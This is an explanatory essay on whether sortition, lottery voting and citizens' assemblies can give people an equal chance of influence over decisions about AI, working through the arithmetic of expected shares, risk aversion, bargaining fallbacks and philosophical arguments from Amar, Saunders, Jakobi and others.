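# Sortition and Lottery Voting as Ways to Give Everyone an Equal Chance of Influence over AI

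## What sortition and lottery voting are, and how they divide influence

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lot, as common-law courts find prospective jurors. In lottery voting, everyone votes, and an official draws one ballot at random to decide the outcome. Political theorists discuss both as alternatives to elections and referendums, and both are relevant to who should control artificial intelligence (AI). Decisions about which AI systems companies may build affect people in nearly every country. If all of humanity made such a decision together, each person would have about one eight-billionth of the influence. A lottery replaces that small but certain share with a small chance, the same for everyone, of a large share.

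### One question, three procedures

Suppose the question is whether companies may release AI systems that can design their own successors without human supervision. Of the people eligible to decide, 60 per cent are against and 40 per cent in favour. All of them take part when asked, and the result is binding.

In a referendum, an electoral authority sets the question and the list of eligible voters, each voter marks yes or no, and the option with more votes becomes the rule. Here the majority votes no, and the result would be the same whether the split was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

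Lottery voting starts with the same wording, the same roll and the same ballots. The clerks then put all the ballots into one container and draw one. There is a 60 per cent chance that it says no, which means a ban, and a 40 per cent chance that it says yes, which means that companies may go ahead. Saunders (2010) points out in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that every voter has the same chance of being the one who decides, but voters on the more popular side are more likely to get their way, because an option's chance grows with the number of people who vote for it. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, this procedure is called random dictatorship, where the "dictator" is only the person whose ballot is drawn. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a well-known theorem about it.

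When a panel is chosen by lot, most people never vote. Organisers invite people whose names they draw from a register, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. They usually use quotas (also known as stratified selection) to make the panel match the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members then meet for days or weeks, hear and question experts and interested parties, deliberate, and finish with a vote or a set of recommendations. If a hundred people drawn purely at random voted on the AI question without deliberating first, the yes side would win a majority a little under 2 times in 100. Deliberation makes the odds harder to calculate, since members may change their minds.

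### Where they come from

Classical Athenians filled most of their public offices by lot. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, they chose the Council of Five Hundred this way, with fifty members from each of ten tribes, along with all the magistrates for routine administration except a few, such as the military treasurer and the superintendent of springs. They elected military officers. To draw lots, they used a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots. Officials put citizens' name tokens into the slots and released coloured dice from a tube to accept or reject a whole row at a time.

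Jakobi (2019) recounts in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* that officials changed every year, so almost every citizen held an office at least once in his life. She adds that women and slaves were excluded from the draw. A lottery gives an equal chance only to the people included in it, and someone has to decide first who they are.

Lottery voting is much younger than sortition. The American legal scholar Akhil Amar presented it in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984) as a thought experiment about legislatures, and wrote that nobody had ever used it. Voters in each district would vote for candidates as they do now, but a single ballot drawn at random would fill the seat, so a candidate with 60 per cent of the votes would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Amar was concerned about minorities whom the majority outvotes in district after district. He calculated that in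 a legislature of 100 seats, a party with 5 per cent support in every district would have about a 90 per cent chance of winning between two and eight seats, and less than a 0.6 per cent chance of winning none. Redrawing the boundaries between districts of equal size would not change the number of seats a party should expect to win.

Those results depend on holding many draws. Amar insisted that his procedure should not fill a post such as governor, because an eccentric governor could paralyse a state, while one eccentric among fifty legislators can do little harm. He also rejected it for votes on single issues, because the losers could resubmit their proposal the next day. A ban on resubmission would be hard to enforce, since someone would have to judge how much a proposal must change to count as new.

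This objection applies to the AI question above. If companies could ask again after each refusal, and opinion stayed at 60 to 40 against, the chance of at least one yes in five draws would be 92 per cent. A system may be hard to withdraw once released. Saunders does defend extending lottery voting from choosing representatives to direct decisions by a group, but using it on a single question about AI would require a rule about when the question could be asked again. Electing a council on AI by lottery voting, with one draw per seat, would be closer to what Amar had in mind.

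A modern citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot, usually with quotas, that hears evidence, deliberates, and makes recommendations or decisions. Most practical experience with sortition outside the courts comes from these assemblies and from smaller citizens' juries and panels. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* describes a "deliberative wave" building since the 1980s, in which public authorities bring such groups together for at least a full day, and often much longer, on matters from climate change to infrastructure. The report draws on nearly 300 cases between 1986 and October 2019, according to *The OECD* (2020), a notice on the sortition blog Equality by Lot. Some theorists want a lottocracy, in which bodies chosen by lot replace elected legislatures. In the version by Alexander Guerrero that Jakobi examines, the people drawn would serve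 as full-time paid politicians for three years, with a third of them replaced each year.

### Impact, influence and the moment of the draw

"Influence" is a loose word for what these procedures divide. In his 1990 essay *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished impact from influence. A person's impact is the difference they can make on their own, by voting for or choosing one decision rather than another. Their influence also includes the difference they make by leading or inducing others to believe, vote or choose as they do. If a censor silences one voter and leaves another free to speak, their impact stays equal because each still has one vote, but their influence becomes very unequal. Similarly, a voter who owns a newspaper has the same impact as one who cannot afford to buy a copy, but much more influence.

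All voters in a referendum have equal impact, but their influence depends on money, fame, skill and the freedom to speak. Lottery voting does not remove that inequality. If a broadcaster among 8 billion voters persuades a million others to vote as she does, her own ballot still has a 1 in 8 billion chance of being drawn, but the chance that either hers or one of her followers' is drawn is about 1 in 8,000. Members of a panel have equal votes, but a fluent member may sway the rest, and so may an expert witness who has no vote.

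Dworkin also distinguished between comparing private citizens with one another, the horizontal dimension, and comparing them with officials, the vertical one. He noted that a dictatorship may do perfectly well on the horizontal test, because all its citizens equally lack political power. Once a panel is chosen by lot, there is a vertical gap in impact between the few who now have a vote on the matter and everyone else.

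Equality can be judged before the draw (ex ante), by people's chances of having power, or after it (ex post), by the power they actually hold. In *Lottery Voting*, a later restatement of his idea, Amar (1995) appeals to ex ante equality, since each ballot in the drum has an equal chance of winning. After the draw, only one voter has decided the outcome. A referendum gives voters equal impact in both senses. A panel is equal ex ante only if everyone has the same chance of a seat, and volunteering and quotas can make those chances unequal. Once the panel is chosen, its members have equal power among themselves but more than the rest of the population.

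### The arithmetic

If control over a decision is one unit and N people are eligible, a referendum gives each person 1/N of the unit for certain. Lottery voting gives each person a 1/N chance of the whole unit and otherwise nothing. On a panel of k members with equal votes, drawn with equal odds, each eligible person has a k/N chance of a seat, and each seat carries 1/k of the unit.

A person's expected share of influence is their chance of holding any influence multiplied by the share they would then hold. For a panel of k people drawn at random from a population of N, this is (k/N) × (1/k) = 1/N, whatever the size of the panel. The same calculation covers lottery voting, where k = 1, and a referendum, where k = N because everyone is in effect on the panel.

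The spread of a person's share depends on the size of the panel. It can be measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. The square of a person's share is 1/k² with probability k/N and zero otherwise, so its average is 1/(kN). Subtracting the square of the expected share gives a variance of 1/(kN) − 1/N². The variance is greatest when one ballot decides, falls as the panel grows, and reaches zero at k = N.

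With N at 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, the figures are as follows.

| Procedure | Chance of holding any control | Share held, if any | Expected share | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | certain | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 0 |
| Lottery voting (k = 1) | 1 in 8 billion | all of it | 1 in 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Panel of 100 | 1 in 80 million | one hundredth | 1 in 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
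| Panel of 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | one thousandth | 1 in 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |

Each member of the panel of 1,000 holds 8 million times the equal share of influence. The other 7,999,999,000 people have no influence, even though the variance is a thousand times smaller than under lottery voting and so closer to the referendum's.

Repeating the draw would give each person a much smaller chance of serving at world scale than it did in Athens. If a world authority drew a new panel of 1,000 people every day, each for a different question, it would fill about 29 million seats over an 80-year lifetime. If the population stayed at 8 billion, a person would have about a 1 in 270 chance of ever serving, so nearly everyone would go through life without getting a seat. Athens could come close to giving every citizen a turn because it had many offices and few citizens.

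The single unit of control is a fairly crude accounting convention. It leaves out influence in Dworkin's sense, as well as the power of whoever words the question or picks the experts. It also applies fully only if the result is binding. If a government follows an assembly's advice only when it wants to, the members share much less than one unit.

A share of control also differs from the probability of casting a deciding vote, which many people have in mind when they say that a vote counts for little. The lawyer John Banzhaf argued in 1966 that each voter should have an equal chance of casting a decisive vote. Amar replied that this chance depends on how everyone else votes in ordinary elections, but not in lottery voting.

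If 8 billion other people voted in a referendum by tossing fair coins, one more vote would break a tie about once in 112,000 referendums, far more often than the 1/N given in the table. If each of them instead had a 51 per cent chance of voting no, the probability would be a decimal with nearly 700,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Under lottery voting, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is about 1 in 8 billion in both cases. The two measures can therefore rank the same procedures differently, and their ranking on the second depends on how close people expect the vote to be.

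The procedures are equal on the first measure, each person's expected share of influence. Someone who cared only about that number would be indifferent between a vote in a referendum of 8 billion people, a ticket in a lottery for one of 1,000 seats, and a ballot in a drum from which one deciding ballot is drawn. Most people are probably not indifferent, which raises the question of what could make one way of spreading influence better than another when the expected share is the same.

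## When a small chance of large influence is worth more than a sure tiny share

Economists usually compare a gamble with a sure thing using expected utility. Utility is a number for how good a person considers an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. Two options with the same expected amount of something can differ greatly in expected utility, because having ten times as much is seldom ten times as good.

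### Dividing a prize or drawing for it

Suppose each of N = 8 billion people has wealth w, and AI produces a new fortune worth Nw, as much as everyone already owns combined. A government could divide it equally, which would double everyone's wealth to 2w. Or it could hold a lottery and give the whole fortune to one person, who would then have (N + 1)w while everyone else stayed at w. Each person's expected gain is w either way.

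If utility is linear, every extra unit of wealth adds the same amount, so a person should be indifferent between the equal division and the draw. Most people probably benefit less from each extra unit than from the one before, which makes them risk-averse. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. The equal division then adds ln 2w − ln w = ln 2, or about 0.69. The draw adds ln(N + 1), about 22.8, with a probability of 1 in 8 billion, so its expected gain is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Square-root utility, under which four times the wealth is twice as good, implies less risk aversion. If w is 1, the equal division adds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the draw's expected gain is (√(N + 1) − 1)/N, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

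The units of utility in the table below differ between rows, but the last column can be compared across them. It gives the chance of winning the whole fortune that a person would want in exchange for the sure share.

| Utility | Gain from equal division | Expected gain from the draw | Chance of winning that would match the sure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (w = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |
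| Square root (w = 1) | 0.41 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1 in 216,000 |
| Logarithmic | 0.69 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1 in 33 |

So when people can divide control and each use their part separately, even mild risk aversion favours the sure share by a wide margin.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss a similar choice, in which a donor cannot decide whether money does more good against poverty or for animal welfare and is strongly drawn to splitting the budget. The two philosophers doubt that such donors would be just as happy to flip a weighted coin for the whole budget. This is their judgement rather than a survey result, but it seems right. They infer that either the money's value to such donors is not really linear, or splitting is not really better than giving everything to one cause.

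*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) models a draw in which a developer picks one person at random and deploys an AI system with that person's ideal impact on the world. If people's preferences over impact are linear, the developer can skip the draw and train a single model towards the average of everyone's ideals, since each person would expect to do as well from that model as from the draw.

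### When a tiny share achieves nothing

Unlike a small sum of money, which still buys something, a small amount of influence may achieve nothing. Suppose a woman wants the rules for AI developers to include one extra safety test, and needs 1 per cent of control over the rules to get it in. Her utility is 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she fails. Her equal share in a referendum of 8 billion people is far below that threshold, so her expected utility is zero. A seat on a panel of 100 people drawn by lot would give her the 1 per cent she needs. Her chance of getting a seat, and therefore her expected utility, is 1 in 80 million.

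A panel of 1,000 would give her ten times the chance of a seat that the panel of 100 does, but each seat would carry only 0.1 per cent of the control, so her expected utility would be back at zero. Lottery voting would give her more control than she needs, but with only a hundredth of the chance that the panel of 100 offers. In general, if someone needs a share t, a panel of k people is worth k/N to them as long as 1/k is at least t, and nothing if the panel is larger. The best size for them is therefore 1/t, the largest panel that still gives each member enough control.

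This argument treats her as acting alone. If 80 million voters want the same test, together they hold 1 per cent of the votes in the referendum. The threshold matters most to people who cannot find allies or who have aims few others share. Treating a panel seat as 1 per cent of the influence is also a simplification. If she sits on a panel of 101 that decides by majority, and the other 100 members vote as if tossing coins, her vote breaks a tie about 8 per cent of the time. If the others lean clearly one way, it almost never does. The chance to question experts and propose wording may well be worth more to her than the vote.

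Pooling can make a wide spread of control valuable even where small shares do achieve something. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-term effects of AI, imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves, which they value at 1, or to create something that everyone values at 0.001. Left alone, every owner picks the simulations and gets 1. If all of them agree to switch, each gets a million times 0.001, which is 1,000. If a draw gave all the galaxies to one selfish winner with linear utility, the winner would have nobody to make that agreement with, and each person's expected value before the draw would be 1. Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be spread fairly widely, provided that people also get better at coordinating.

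Some decisions, such as whether to ban AI systems that design their own successors, cannot be divided into shares. When there are only two possible outcomes, the shape of a person's utility function doesn't matter. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, a person's expected utility is the probability that their side wins.

If opinion is 60 to 40 against release, as before, a supporter of release should therefore prefer lottery voting to a referendum, however cautious they are, and an opponent should prefer the referendum. Nearly all of the supporter's 40 per cent chance of winning comes from other supporters' ballots.

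Someone who did not know which side they would be on would have a 60 per cent chance of getting their way in the referendum. Under lottery voting, that chance would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. That person should prefer the referendum unless the minority has more than one and a half times as much at stake per person as the majority.

### A one in 5 billion chance of the universe

Wei Dai (2010) uses much larger numbers in *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong. Dai treats a future under a singleton, a single power that controls everything, as worth the same as a 1 in 5 billion chance of controlling the universe. The post compares projects a person might work on, not voting rules.

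Dai assumes a 1 per cent chance that the singleton will arise. If it does not, the person gets one five-billionth of the solar system's resources, and others take the rest of the universe. Project A would raise the chance of a singleton from 1 to 1.001 per cent. Project B would make the person a million times richer if no singleton arises. Dai measures resources in negentropy, roughly the capacity to do useful work or computation, and puts it at 10¹²⁰ bits for the universe and 10⁷⁷ for the solar system. The person is an egoist who sees a 99 per cent chance that their utility grows with the logarithm of negentropy and a 1 per cent chance that it grows with the square root.

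With logarithmic utility, project B is far better. Becoming a million times richer adds about 13.8 to utility, and the person has a 99 per cent chance of being in the future where this counts. A 1 in 5 billion chance of the universe is worth only about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With square-root utility, project A is far better, because the universe is worth 10⁶⁰ and the same chance of it is worth 2 × 10⁵⁰. Project A makes that prospect more likely by one part in 100,000, a gain of 2 × 10⁴⁵, while project B adds about 4.4 × 10³⁶.

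Square-root utility favoured the sure share when 8 billion people divided a fortune, but here it favours the gamble because the prize is so much larger than the resources to be shared. If N people split resources S equally, each gets a utility of √(S/N). An equal chance at a prize R times as large gives each of them an expected utility of √(RS)/N, which is higher when R exceeds N. The universe has 10⁴³ times the negentropy of the solar system, so R is far above 5 billion. A lottery for control over AI would have this advantage only if giving one person control hugely increased what there was to control.

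Dai then compares two ways of handling the person's doubt about their own values. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed treating it like any other uncertainty, weighting each utility function by its probability and adding the results. One per cent of 2 × 10⁴⁵ is still enormous, so project A wins. Dai adds that project A would win even if it raised the chance of a singleton by only 10⁻³⁰. But on the post's figures, the two projects break even at an increase of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so project A would lose.

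The sum also depends on putting logarithms and square roots on a common scale, and one commenter pointed out that the post doesn't establish which scale to use. If both functions ran from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning control of the whole universe, project B would come out clearly ahead.

The other approach came from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who proposed negotiation between imaginary delegates, each with bargaining power proportional to the person's confidence in the view that delegate represents. Dai expected the logarithmic delegate to win the vote for project B by 99 to 1. Ord replied in the comments that he and Bostrom would simply multiply out a case like this. When they did use delegates, they would prefer two alternatives to plain majority voting. One was a random dictator, which would give project A a 1 per cent chance. The other was bargaining that also covered later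 decisions, so that the square-root delegate could give way on most of those to win this one.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later worked out a version of the bargaining approach in detail and tentatively judged it inferior to at least one way of maximising expected value. In the abstract of the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the comparison an open question.

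### The random draw as a fallback

Several of Dai's readers found the 1 in 5 billion chance bizarre, because governments do not pick a citizen at random and devote the country's resources to that person's wishes. The defence in the comments was that the figure is a lower bound. A singleton that could not work out how to merge everyone's values could always pick one person at random and follow that person's values, so any merger it chose instead should be at least as good. For example, if people's utility grows more slowly than their resources, equal shares would beat the draw. With square-root utility and 5 billion people, an equal share of the universe would be worth about 70,000 times as much to each person as a 1 in 5 billion chance of getting all of it.

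One critic answered that what a world government could do is irrelevant if everyone knows it will not do it. Nearly all the utility in the calculation came from the hope of becoming dictator of the universe, so without that hope little utility remains. The critic has a point, because the lower bound assumes a power that is trying to serve everyone, and a ruler who serves only himself gives other people neither a share nor a lottery ticket.

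In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what happens if the parties fail to agree. No party will accept less than it would get there, and a party with little to gain from a deal is in a stronger position to hold out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list a "random dictator point" as one possible disagreement point, alongside doing nothing and a point where every party gets its worst available result. The parties in their model are moral theories that one person is unsure about, and the random dictator point selects the act each theory ranks highest with a probability equal to the person's confidence in that theory.

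Sometimes no agreement can improve on the fallback for everyone. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) describes people whose ideal outcomes lie at the two ends of a line. If they all bargain at once under John Nash's standard bargaining rule, they end up at the fallback, wherever it is on the line, because any move towards one group's ideal is a move away from the other's. The yes-or-no question about AI has the same structure. If the fallback is a 40 per cent chance of release, any change in the odds makes one side worse off.

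A third option can resolve the disagreement. Suppose that release under strict human supervision is worth 0.7 to both sides, where 1 is getting exactly what they want and 0 is losing. The draw is worth 0.4 to supporters of release and 0.6 to opponents, so both should take the compromise. Combining several decisions can have the same effect. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two moral theories disagree about two choices, and the stakes are much higher for one theory in the first choice and for the other theory in the second. If a coin settles each choice, the expected value is 0 under both theories. If each choice follows the theory with more at stake in it, the value is 9 out of a possible 10 under both.

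In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) build this idea into voting rules. They count an option as a potential consensus if voters would prefer it to letting one randomly drawn voter choose. In the simplest rule they examine, every voter names a compromise and a personal favourite. If everyone names the same compromise, that option wins. Otherwise, the organisers draw one ballot at random, and the favourite named on it wins.

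*Towards a New Democracy* contains an objection to random fallbacks. If a group tosses a coin between two options whenever it fails to agree, a lone dissenter can block consensus and get a 50 per cent chance of winning. Drawing one ballot at random instead cuts that chance to one divided by the number of voters, which removes most of the reward for blocking. But if agreement must be unanimous, one stubborn or careless voter among 8 billion would still trigger the draw for everybody.

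Heitzig and Simmons designed a rule called MaxParC to deal with holdouts. Voters say how much dissent they will tolerate before they withdraw support from an option. Suppose 99 per cent of voters approve supervised release on condition that fewer than 5 per cent refuse. Only 1 per cent refuse, so the condition is met. The organisers then draw one ballot at random, and the most widely approved option on it wins. Supervised release has a 99 per cent chance of winning, and the holdouts keep a 1 per cent chance of getting what they want.

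In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, average voter satisfaction was 57 per cent when a randomly drawn ballot decided, about 61 per cent with the compromises reached under MaxParC, and about 67 per cent under most of the majority methods. Satisfaction was measured on a scale from each voter's least preferred option (0 per cent) to their favourite (100 per cent).

All of these rules assume that an electoral authority will hold the draw if agreement fails. When governments or companies are competing to control AI, the fallback may instead be a fight. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that rivals with different values can all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for a winner-takes-all prize. Such a fight is also a kind of lottery, but the odds depend on strength, and the fight can destroy part of the prize. A government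 that thinks it has an even chance of winning will not accept a fallback that gives everyone on Earth, including its own citizens, a 1 in 8 billion chance.

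## Philosophical arguments on whether an equal chance is political equality

People can get more of what they want from a procedure that is unfair to some of them. Political philosophers therefore ask whether equal chances of influence are enough for political equality separately from what those chances are worth to the people who hold them. Political equality is the principle that no citizen has a greater claim than another to a say in common decisions. Saunders argues that equal chances can be enough in lottery voting, and Jakobi makes a similar case for lottocracy.

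### Democracy without majority rule

Saunders distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. He defines a democracy as a group whose decisions respond appropriately to the wishes its members express. Political equality means that each member has equal influence, or an equal chance of influence, over those decisions. Majority rule means that the option with the most votes wins. None of these implies another. A country that gave women two votes on a matter affecting them more than men would be democratic but not politically equal. But if one person had a million votes, the others might have no effective influence, which would threaten democracy.

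Lottery voting counts as democratic on these definitions because votes set each option's odds of winning, and as equal because every ballot has the same chance of being drawn. It is not majority rule, since the less popular option can win. Saunders uses the procedure mainly as a test case. If it is both democratic and equal, anyone who favours majority rule needs a reason beyond democracy and equality.

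Saunders wants definitions that rival theories of democracy can share, but people who think equality concerns the power citizens actually hold will reject this one because of the phrase "chance of". *Democracy Without Voting*, which proposes a standing register of party preferences in place of elections, takes that view. It lists lottery voting among the schemes that "give up core features of democracy", because lottery voting "gives ultimate power to a single vote". Saunders would reply that every vote had the same power until the draw. He needs an argument about fairness to show that power before the draw is what matters, and he bases it on minorities that never win.

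### The permanent minority

Suppose nine people have one vote each, and five of them always vote together. The other four get what they want only when the five want it too, and their votes never make a difference. Saunders does not object to majority rule when different people are in the majority on different questions, since everyone can then expect to win more often than they lose. But when the same people know before every vote that they will lose, he compares the procedure to tossing a biased coin.

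Suppose a population splits 60 to 40 on 100 yes-or-no decisions, with the same people on each side every time. The table shows the average number of decisions each side would win.

| Procedure | Wins for the 60 per cent | Wins for the 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the two options | 50 | 50 |
| Lottery voting | 60 | 40 |
| Taking turns in proportion to numbers | 60 | 40 |
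| New random panel of 101 each time, voting by majority without deliberation | about 98 | about 2 |

Under lottery voting, the minority has about a 97 per cent chance of winning between 30 and 50 of the 100 decisions. Its chance of losing all of them is less than 1 in 10²².

Fewer people get their way overall under lottery voting than under majority rule. Saunders gives the example of a group of eight people who split five to three on eight decisions. Under majority rule, each of the five gets eight wins and the other three get none, for a total of 40 wins. If each side won in proportion to its numbers, each of the five would get five wins and each of the three would get three, for a total of 34. Saunders prefers the second distribution because everyone has some share in running the group's affairs.

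A coin toss would give the minority an even better chance of winning, so Saunders has to explain why fairness requires each group's chance to be proportional to its size. He imagines a society with three-quarters "economizers", who always want the cheaper policy, and one-quarter "aesthetes", who will pay for trees and clean streets. Over four decisions, it seems unfair for the economizers to win every time. But if a coin toss settled each decision, the aesthetes would win two of the four on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population.

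Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about rescue. John Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five others, so that each of the six has an even chance. T. M. Scanlon objects that the extra people in the larger group could complain that their presence made no difference, and concludes that the rescuer should save the five. A weighted lottery would give the five a five in six chance of being saved. Saunders thinks weighting by numbers suits voting even better than rescue, because voters want to be counted as well as to win, and because in politics it is often unclear that either outcome is worse overall.

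Proportionate chances do not guarantee proportionate results. Over four decisions, the aesthetes would have a 32 per cent chance of losing every time. Saunders accepts this because even an unlucky minority goes into the next vote with a real chance. He rejects taking turns because it is unclear how it would work if the groups were not fixed, and because each side would try to get the important decisions onto the agenda when its turn came. The worry about the agenda is serious, but the groups are fixed when there is a permanent minority, and in that case taking turns looks better than he allows.

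The argument also concerns groups more than individuals. In a population of 10 million, a member of the 40 per cent has about a 1 in 100,000 chance that any of the 100 decisive ballots will be hers. She wins 40 times because the draw picks people who agree with her. Someone whose views nobody shares has the same chance of casting a decisive ballot but would almost certainly lose all 100 decisions, so lottery voting helps permanent minorities only if they are fairly large.

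Sortition would not necessarily help the minority too. The minority would do barely better with randomly drawn panels than under majority rule, because a large panel reproduces the population's majority. Deliberation could help the minority by changing panel members' minds, but that improvement would come from the deliberation rather than the equal chance of a seat.

### Extremists, persuasion and consistency

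Lottery voting gives every minority a small chance of winning, including fanatics. Saunders answers that a racist party's policies are wrong because they are unjust, and they would be just as unjust if a majority backed them. Courts can strike down unjust laws under either lottery voting or majority rule. He would also allow a threshold, for example 10 per cent of the vote, below which an option has no chance of winning. This gives up some equality for safety, as many countries with proportional representation do when they deny seats to very small parties. He adds that some people vote for extremists in protest, assuming the extremists will lose, and might be more careful if any ballot could decide the outcome.

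A related worry is that people have no reason to accept half of what they want if they have a chance of getting all of it. Saunders concedes that rewarding unreasonable demands would be a serious problem for lottery voting. He suggests making votes public so that people have to press such demands openly, and he hopes that the prospect of losing will make everyone think about the losers. Heitzig and Simmons's rules seem a more direct remedy, since they let voters agree on a compromise before anyone draws a ballot.

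Critics also say that lottery voting fails to reward good arguments. If debate moves an evenly split group to 75 to 25, the smaller side can still win. Saunders replies with the example of a group that starts at 90 to 10 and ends at 60 to 40. The minority has been far more persuasive, but it still gets nothing under majority rule, whereas lottery voting raises its chance of winning from 10 to 40 per cent. He adds that a majority sure of winning can ignore everyone else under majority rule, while under lottery voting each person it persuades raises its chance of winning.

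Finally, different sides might win related decisions and produce incoherent policies. Majority rule can do this too. Lower taxes, more spending on schools and more spending on defence may each have majority support even if the government can afford only two of them. Saunders would put policies that depend on each other into a single vote, or announce one result before people vote on the next. To stop losers from trying again at once, he would have people vote on how long the winning policy should stay protected when they vote on the policy itself. Voters would choose that period before knowing whether they had won, so they would weigh the risk of being stuck with a bad policy against the benefit of securing a good one.

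These replies apply to a limited range of cases. Saunders defends lottery voting only where majority rule would shut out a persistent minority. He thinks it works best for conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, and probably where trust is high and the stakes are fairly small, as when friends choose a restaurant. A vote on releasing AI systems that design their own successors would meet few of those conditions. The disagreement would be partly about facts, such as how dangerous the systems are, and many voters would consider one outcome terrible.

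### A vote or a chance of a seat

Lottery voting lets everyone keep their vote, but the lottocracy that Jakobi defends would replace citizens' vote in parliamentary elections with an equal chance of becoming full-time legislators. She argues that an equal chance of considerable influence outweighs a guaranteed vote with a minimal effect.

Jakobi uses figures from Germany, where 61.5 million people could vote and parliament had 709 members. Each member therefore represented about 86,700 voters. If everyone voted, one person's share in electing one member would be about 0.0012 per cent, and their share in the composition of the whole parliament about 0.0000017 per cent. Jakobi concludes that an equal vote has mostly symbolic value.

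By the same division, if Germany drew 709 members by lot from 61.5 million people, each person would have a chance of about 1 in 86,700, which is again 0.0012 per cent. The figures are therefore no reason to prefer the chance to the vote. If 0.0012 per cent of a say in choosing one member is too little to matter, a 0.0012 per cent chance of being that member may be too little as well. Jakobi admits that the chance would be small. If a third of the seats changed hands each year, as in the scheme she discusses, someone with 60 years of adult life would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of ever serving. With elections every four years, the same person could vote about 15 times.

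Jakobi's argument is stronger when she compares the lottery with the right to stand for election. Nearly every German adult has that right in law, but using it takes money and connections, hurdles that a fair draw would remove. She cites research showing that constituency candidates of the two largest parties paid, on average, between 6,600 and 10,500 euros of their own money towards their campaigns. Graduates made up 91 per cent of one recent parliament but less than 15 per cent of the population.

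She acknowledges that this compares an ideal lottery with real elections, which she calls "to a certain degree unfair", and that reforms could make elections more equal. But she suggests that lottocracy may do better than even ideal elections, because elections always need some way of choosing candidates.

Jakobi uses Dworkin's distinction to say that lottocracy offers an equal chance of influence, while elections offer only equal impact. This does not quite fit the definitions she quotes. A person who wins a seat in the draw gains impact, because they can vote on every law. But influence also depends on swaying others through things like charisma, reputation, skill, threats and bribes, which the draw does not provide.

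The draw stops money and reputation from deciding who gets a seat. The seat may then bring some influence, since people listen to legislators. So lottocracy gives everyone an equal chance of a large impact, but inequalities of influence can persist both inside and outside parliament.

Jakobi argues separately that a random parliament would probably represent the interests and attitudes of people who never get a seat better than a parliament drawn mainly from one social class, because it would probably resemble the population in age, education and outlook. That may be true, but it supports resemblance rather than equal chances, because an organiser could produce the same resemblance with quotas that gave some people better odds than others.

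Jakobi's later dissertation, *Lottocracy as Democracy* (2023), suggests that she also thought those people lacked something. It keeps Dworkin's definitions but includes a section on a "participation deficit of lottocracy", followed by one on elections of topics.

### Rulers and ruled

If a village drew a lord by lot from all its inhabitants to rule for life, everyone would have the same chance of being chosen, but one person would then give orders for decades while the rest obeyed. Philosophers who see equality as a relationship between people object to this arrangement, however fair the draw. Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it is an important part of a society in which people relate as social equals, with no superiors or inferiors. He holds that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say.

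Umbers (2018) similarly argues in *Against Lottocracy* that political lotteries necessarily create objectionable social and political inequalities in a way that democracies do not.

If this is right, Jakobi's point that a vote is mostly symbolic is much weaker. A vote may matter because it shows that its holder is nobody's subject, even if it barely changes the result. Jakobi agrees that political equality concerns citizens' public status, but doubts that equal votes are the best way to secure it.

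Parker (2011), in *Randomness and Legitimacy in Selecting Democratic Representatives*, draws on the political theorist Bernard Manin to describe how the meaning of political equality has changed. In ancient Athens it meant an equal opportunity to rule, whereas in modern states it means an equal right to consent to those who rule. A lottocracy would restore the ancient kind of equality and give up the modern one.

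One reply is that elections create rulers too. A German citizen already lives under 709 members of parliament who have far more power than she has. Defenders of sortition add that rotation, short terms and limited powers can keep the people drawn from becoming a superior class. If the village drew a new lord every month and let him decide only about the common pasture, he would have little power over the others and would soon be an ordinary villager again.

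Rotation works much better in a village than in a large country. With a 1 in 4,300 chance of ever serving, nearly all Germans would never get a turn to rule. Parker concedes that any sense of taking part fades as the lifetime odds of selection approach zero. The argument from short terms is stronger, since they stop anyone from holding power over others for long or making a career of it. But the institution would remain, and most people would spend their whole lives under decisions they had no vote on.

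Limiting a panel's powers goes furthest towards meeting the objection, and Umbers supports one arrangement of this kind. He argues that elected politicians tend to neglect the interests of people with cognitive disabilities, and he proposes a citizens' assembly to review existing policy and draft reforms, which would then go to a referendum. *Umbers: Against Lottocracy* (2019), a post on Equality by Lot, contains passages from his dissertation in which he calls such an assembly "perfectly consistent with the requirements of political equality". His model is an assembly on electoral reform that met in British Columbia in 2004. His objection therefore concerns who makes the final decision. If everyone votes on a panel's proposals, each person again has an equal share of that decision, although the panel still has considerable power because it chooses what they vote on.

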